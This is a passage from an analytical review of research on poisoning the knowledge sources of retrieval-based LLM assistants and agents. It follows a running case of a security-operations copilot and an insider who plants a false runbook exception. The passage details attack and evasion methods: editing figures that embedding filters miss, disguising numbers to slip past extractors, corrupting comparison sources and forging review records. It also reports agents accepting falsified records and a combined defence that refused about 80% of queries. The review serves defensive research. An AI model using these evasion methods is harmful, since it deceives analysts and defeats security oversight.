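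A larger penalty restored much of the accuracy, mainly by excluding untrusted notes. When the correct answers came through untrusted channels, accuracy fell to about 4%. Karunanidhi stresses that a trust label records how a note arrived, not whether it is true. The administrator's comment would arrive through a trusted channel, so a larger penalty would not affect it.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter gave the maximum trust score of 1.0 to all 82 notes it accepted, though 54 of them were malicious.

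### The construction-regulation study

He built an assistant that answered questions about building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attacker could add documents but not change existing ones. One defence compared documents with a list of approved files and their digital fingerprints, and ranked any that weren't listed much lower. A second compared figures with a table of official values, and a third checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

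The approved list was by far the most effective of the three defences. In the main test, on 72 questions with planted documents, it cut attack success from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised correct answers from 42% to 86%, with no refusals. Combining all three defences cut attack success to zero, but mostly because the system refused to answer about 80% of the time. It gave correct answers only 17% of the time.

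The approved list worked without judging whether a document was true. He points out that it therefore can't tell a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment that nobody has listed yet. To measure the effect of this limitation, he added a real 2026 amendment and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 when it was present but unlisted, and 16 when it was listed.

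Keeping the amendment off the list seemed harmless only because the filter leaked. The system also built a graph of the people, objects and rules mentioned in its documents, with a short description of each. The filter blocked the text of the unlisted amendment, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through these descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions He could check. Planted falsehoods reached the model the same way.

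In a separate test, He invented amendments to three rules, and all 18 answers repeated the false figure and said it had replaced the old one. Many of these answers still counted as correct because they also mentioned the original figure. Similarly, a false exception in a runbook can leave the normal rule in place and tell the reader that the rule doesn't apply to this server.

He advises organisations to add documents only through an authenticated, logged process and to treat permission to add them as a privileged role. That would keep out the attacker in the study. But the administrator could well hold that role for the backup server's runbook, and his false exception would then be on the approved list and get the same trust score as every genuine document.

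## Tests in which an authorised editor changes existing content

The attacker in He's construction-regulation study could add documents but not change existing ones. The backup server's administrator maintains its runbook, so he can change one number on a page that analysts already use. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) tested this kind of attack on US tax guidance. The attacker has valid credentials, as an insider or through a compromised source, and alters a figure in a genuine document, such as by raising the standard deduction, an amount of income that taxpayers can exclude from tax, from $15,000 to $15,500. An assistant that retrieves the page then gives taxpayers the wrong amount.

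### Why embeddings miss a changed number

Several defences against poisoned documents compare embeddings and discard any passage that looks out of place. To test whether they could detect a changed figure, Patil made 174 edits to 12 passages and measured the cosine similarity between each passage's embeddings before and after the edit. A similarity of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Raising a deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the similarity at 0.9998. No edit lowered it by as much as 0.05 with either of the two embedding models tested. With one of the models, the size of the change hardly mattered, since edits of less than 1% and edits that more than doubled a figure both lowered the similarity by 0.0011 on average.

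Other research also suggests that embedding models are poor at telling numbers apart. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on financial questions, each with two possible answers that differed only in a number. One question asked who owned over 15% of a company, and the answers gave the same investor a 20% or 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models did somewhat better, and one reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8, so the weakness may shrink as embedding models improve.

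Patil sums up the tax results as a "1,459×" gap between the change in a figure and the change in its embedding. This number means very little because the two changes have no common unit. The published formula divides dollars by a distance between embeddings, so measuring in cents would multiply the result by 100. The formula would also give a result in the millions for the $50,000 edit, so the 1,459 presumably compares percentages instead, but 1% of a tax deduction and 1% of an embedding aren't comparable either.

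The paper also offers a proof that all embedding-based defences have this blind spot. An embedding model splits a passage into *n* tokens (words or parts of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and in the proof averages the lists. If an edit replaces *t* tokens, the average can move by at most

*(t ÷ n) × B*

where *B* is the largest change in any one token's list. In a long passage this is small, however much money is involved. But the proof assumes that the lists for all the other tokens stay the same. In a transformer, the usual design for these models, each token's list depends on the tokens around it, so one new number can shift them all. The proof therefore doesn't hold in general, though the measurements don't depend on it.

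Comparing the page with a trusted copy, as CERT recommended, would still reveal the edit, though not which figure was right.

### Signing the altered page

Patil's argument about signatures is simpler and more convincing:

1. The insider holds a valid signing key.
2. He changes the figure and signs the new version.
3. The system confirms that the signature is valid and accepts the page.

A defence that checks only signatures therefore stops this insider no more often than no defence would. This follows without an experiment, although tests of signed notes by Sharma and by Rahman and Kim gave results consistent with it. The argument doesn't apply where a second approver must also sign, because the insider would then need someone else's key. RAGShield uses a signature check to block outsiders and a different method to catch insiders.

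### Comparing each figure with other sources

RAGShield stores the figures from all its documents in a claim registry, a database that records the value each source gives for each item. It handles a new or retrieved passage in four steps.

1. *Extract the values.* The software searches the text for patterns such as dollar amounts, percentages and monthly rates.
2. *Link each value to its subject.* It uses 120 patterns to recognise subjects such as "standard deduction" and 16 more for qualifiers such as "single filer". If a sentence names no subject, as in "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly", it takes the subject from a nearby sentence.
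3. *Compare the value with independent sources.* It looks up the same subject, qualifier and unit in the registry, leaving out the source under test. If at least two other sources have the figure and more than 80% of them agree with the passage, the claim is "verified". If none agree, it is "suspicious", and partial agreement makes it "disputed". One contradicting source is enough to make a claim suspicious. If there is nothing to compare it with, the claim is "unverified".
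4. *Check the date of the change.* US tax figures for the coming year normally come out in October or November and take effect on January 1. The software flags a change at any other time.

Suppose three sources give the deduction as $15,000 and an edited page gives $15,500. No source agrees with the page, so RAGShield marks the claim as suspicious and gives the language model a passage with the $15,000 figure instead. Unlike the filters that score authors, it doesn't need information about who edited the page. It does, however, weight sources by trust when it works out their consensus.

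The calendar is a weaker check than the comparison because an insider, who may well know the schedule, would pass it by changing a figure in November.

### What the 430 attacks tested

In the main test, Patil generated 430 attacks from 2,742 passages in five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Most attacks raised a figure by $100 to $1,000, some raised it by only $1, and others lowered it by about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. RAGShield caught all 430, while a defence that compared embeddings missed 351 (82%).

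According to the paper's abstract, embedding-based defences missed 79–90% of "the same attacks", but that range comes from a smaller test with 100 attacks on a mostly unrelated collection of Wikipedia text. The test covered four such defences. Patil had rebuilt three of them from published descriptions, so the originals might do better. RAGShield also caught all 100 attacks in this test.

The perfect score on the IRS text covers only claims that appeared in two or more passages. Of the 199 different claims in the registry, 86 met this condition, and Patil ran five attacks on each. The test left out the other 113 claims, 57% of the total, which had no second passage to contradict a false figure. For some of the 86, the only other passage may have been in another section of the same publication, where an insider with permission to edit that publication could change both.

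The test for false alarms was also too easy. RAGShield flagged none of 100 harmless passages, but these came from Wikipedia and contained no government figures to check. A fairer test would use genuine updates and old pages that nobody has corrected. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) found that honest sources contradict one another even in Wikipedia, which many people edit and check. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of tampering, though it is a good reason to check the page.

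An attacker who knows about the method can also write a figure in a form the software doesn't recognise. Three forms worked every time: numbers in words, "$15.5K", and percentages of last year's amount. Across seven kinds of disguise, 43 of 139 attempts succeeded. Patil replies that these forms also make the false figure harder for the language model to use. That may have been true of the 1.1-billion-parameter model in the paper's demonstration, but current models can easily read "$15.5K". A better extractor would solve most of this problem, because in these tests the comparison caught every altered value that the software found.

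### When the registry is already wrong

An insider might alter the other sources first. Patil tested this with a registry built from three sources:

| Sources altered beforehand | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| None of 3 | 83.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 83.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 87.5% |
| All 3 | 45.8% |

When two sources are false, RAGShield raises more disputes because the altered sources disagree with the honest one. Some of its flags may fall on the correct figure, so the apparent improvement in detection is misleading. Once most sources are false, the step that swaps in a "correct" passage could replace an honest page with a false one, leaving the company worse off for that figure than it would be without the defence.

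RAGShield also missed a sixth of the attacks in the first row, where all three sources were intact, though the paper calculates that it should detect at least 99.5% of such attacks. The calculation assumes that extraction errors are independent, but they probably aren't, because the same software reads every source.

### A threshold or an approved address

Under the backup server's runbook, analysts might have to investigate if more than 5 gigabytes leave the server in a night. The administrator could change the 5 to 500, or change one digit in an outside address that the runbook lists as approved. An embedding-based filter would probably miss both edits, and both would look like typing errors to anyone who noticed them.

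RAGShield's first two steps would transfer easily. The value is 500, the subject is the backup server, and the qualifier is the amount of data sent out each night. An address is even easier to extract because it has a fixed format. Finding another source would be harder. Many official publications repeat the standard deduction, but the runbook may be the only document that gives this threshold, in which case RAGShield would return "unverified".

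The SOC has to decide what the copilot does with an unverified claim. If the copilot uses the claim, the administrator's edit affects its answer. If it refuses, it may be unable to use much of the runbook, since more than half of the claims in the IRS registry had no second passage and runbooks probably repeat themselves less than tax guidance does. In the main batch of tests of He's evidence check, the check failed to confirm some answers but never found that the evidence contradicted one. Withholding the unconfirmed answers lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points on questions where nobody had tampered with anything.

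A middle course is to treat unverified claims according to their effect. The copilot could repeat an unverified restart procedure with a warning, but leave the alert open if the reason for closing it is an unverified threshold or address.

Closures based on the altered runbook could also count as support for it, as they could with AuthRank. Patil counts sources as independent only if they reach the reader through different publication channels. This isn't strict enough for a SOC, because a ticket and a runbook are different channels even when the analyst copied one from the other. The software would need to trace each record back to where its author got the figure.

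The calendar has no obvious equivalent either, because detection thresholds change when somebody finds that they produce too many false alarms, which can happen in any week. A company could instead expect every change to match an approved change request, but the request is another form of second source.

### Where a second source could come from

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on AI agents that help run networks, recommends establishing a system's status from evidence such as logs, measurements and ticket records. It also warns that old runbook instructions can be worse than none. This is generally good advice, but the administrator wrote his false comment in a ticket record, so a SOC needs to know what each kind of record can confirm and who can change it.

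| Record | What it can confirm about the backup server | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule settings | The threshold that actually raises the alert | May be set differently from the runbook for good reasons |
| Firewall configuration | Whether the network allows the connection | The administrator may have opened it himself |
| Asset inventory | The server's purpose and owner | Often out of date, and the owner may supply the entries |
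| Change approvals | Who approved the transfers, to which address and until when | Worthless if the administrator can write the entry |
| Live telemetry (current measurements from the network) | How much data leaves and where it goes | Cannot show whether anyone approved it |

Only the change approvals are direct evidence of whether the company approved the transfers. The other records can expose false details. For example, the network logs would contradict a runbook that describes a weekly transfer of 5 gigabytes to a supplier if they showed 400 gigabytes going elsewhere every night. But if the administrator accurately describes the nightly transfers he is using to steal data, including the destination address, the logs will match his note. A copilot that counted this match as verification would become more confident in the note's false claim that the company approved the transfers.

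Software can make some of these comparisons routinely. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents that, at every audit, compares its registry of settings with what is running. At first it only reports differences, but after a week without any, it can start to correct them automatically. Automatic correction would be dangerous for runbooks, because if somebody has falsified one of two records, making them match could destroy the evidence in the other. A SOC should probably let such a tool only report differences in anything that affects whether an alert stays open.

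### Altered records in a code graph

Having a second source doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will consult it. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an authorised user falsifies a database they rely on. The database was a knowledge graph, which stores facts as items and links between them. It held about 42 million items describing a company's software, including which functions call which others. Agents queried it through a shared login to answer programmers' questions. The login did not distinguish between users, so anyone who used it could change the records.

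The researchers designed six attacks. Five added false records, 19 in all, and the sixth changed an existing one. In the main experiment, a false record described a function that supposedly made user input safe before it reached a database. The agent had to say whether the program was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. The researchers ran this test 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the agent accepted the false record.

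That count slightly overstates the attack's success, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 added reservations to its answer in six trials. A stricter rule would lower the model's rate from 100% to 80%. The wording of the question mattered much more. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general assessment instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The models mostly hedged, so the drop doesn't mean they had detected the fraud. A SOC could still use the finding when it designs a copilot, since "Is this alert a false alarm?" is also a yes-or-no question.

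Agents were also more likely to accept well-made records. On the three models tested, they accepted none of the records with suspicious names, 15–32% of those with smaller flaws, and all of those that followed the company's naming habits. They also mostly rejected records that recommended obviously insecure code. An administrator's note about approved transfers would neither have a suspicious name nor recommend insecure code.

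The sixth attack is the closest to an edited runbook. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues altered the record of a real function so that it appeared to have passed a security review, then gave the records to three models as text, 30 times each. When the models saw only the current record, all three accepted the false claim every time. When they also saw the earlier version, with no review and no protection, they still accepted the claim in 97–100% of trials.

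In that test, the agents could check only the history, which showed an unsafe function in January and a repaired one in March, as it would after an honest repair. Many people would probably have accepted that history too, but the study included no human reviewers. A better answer would have been that the record lists the function as repaired but nobody has confirmed this from the code. Runbook histories have the same problem, since an honest change to the threshold and a dishonest one leave the same kind of entry.

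### When the second source disagrees or has no record

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also gave three models a second tool, which searched the source code and showed that the invented function did not exist. Two of the models never accepted the false record in ten trials each, and the third accepted it in two of eight trials. Usually the agent pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation, as a SOC would want.

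The test was small and covered only an invented function, and the second source gave an unusually clear answer. If an insider edits the record of a real function, a search will find that function, and the agent has to read the code to discover that the review never happened. The researchers suggest looking for a matching code change or work item whenever a security record changes, but they did not test this.

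A missing record seems much less likely than a contradictory one to make an agent doubt a false claim. In a follow-up to the invented-function attack, an agent that could also search the company's work items found no mention of the supposed protection. It kept its conclusion, explaining that "not all code changes are tracked in work items". This is an example rather than a measured rate, but it is important for the backup server, where the usual sign of a false approval would be an empty search result. A copilot could easily dismiss that result by assuming the approval was given before the company kept proper records.

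Telling a model to be careful doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, instructions to verify everything independently had no measurable effect. A general request to reconsider made the models doubt false records, but they doubted genuine ones just as often. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a small benefit from such instructions in tests with altered web search results. Across 14 models, agents repeated the false answer 68% of the time, and four stronger models tested separately did so about half the time. On a subset of six models, an instruction to check conflicts with further searches reduced the rate from 75% to 70%. The agents often repeated false answers to questions they could answer correctly without searching. A copilot has no such knowledge of what a manager approved last spring, so it has even less basis for doubting the administrator's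 note.

The SOC should therefore use software outside the model to check claimed approvals against a register kept by managers, and leave the alert open if nothing matches. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a prototype that divides the work similarly, with a rule engine setting each alert's severity and response plan, which the language model can read but not change. A false note could still distort the model's explanation, but it couldn't lower the severity.

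The approvals register would then need its own protection. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much can depend on a second source. Language models judged network traffic from the reports of four detection programs, some of which Zhang had corrupted. With three of the four corrupted, models that read only the reports were right at most 13% of the time. Adding a separate check on the raw traffic raised accuracy to 84–88%. But when Zhang introduced errors into the data behind that check, the system repeated them, and it sometimes overruled the four programs when all of them were correct.

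If the copilot depends on the approvals register, the administrator has a reason to falsify that instead of the runbook. The company should deny him and his staff write access to the register, and the SOC could pick a few entries each month and ask the named managers whether they approved them.
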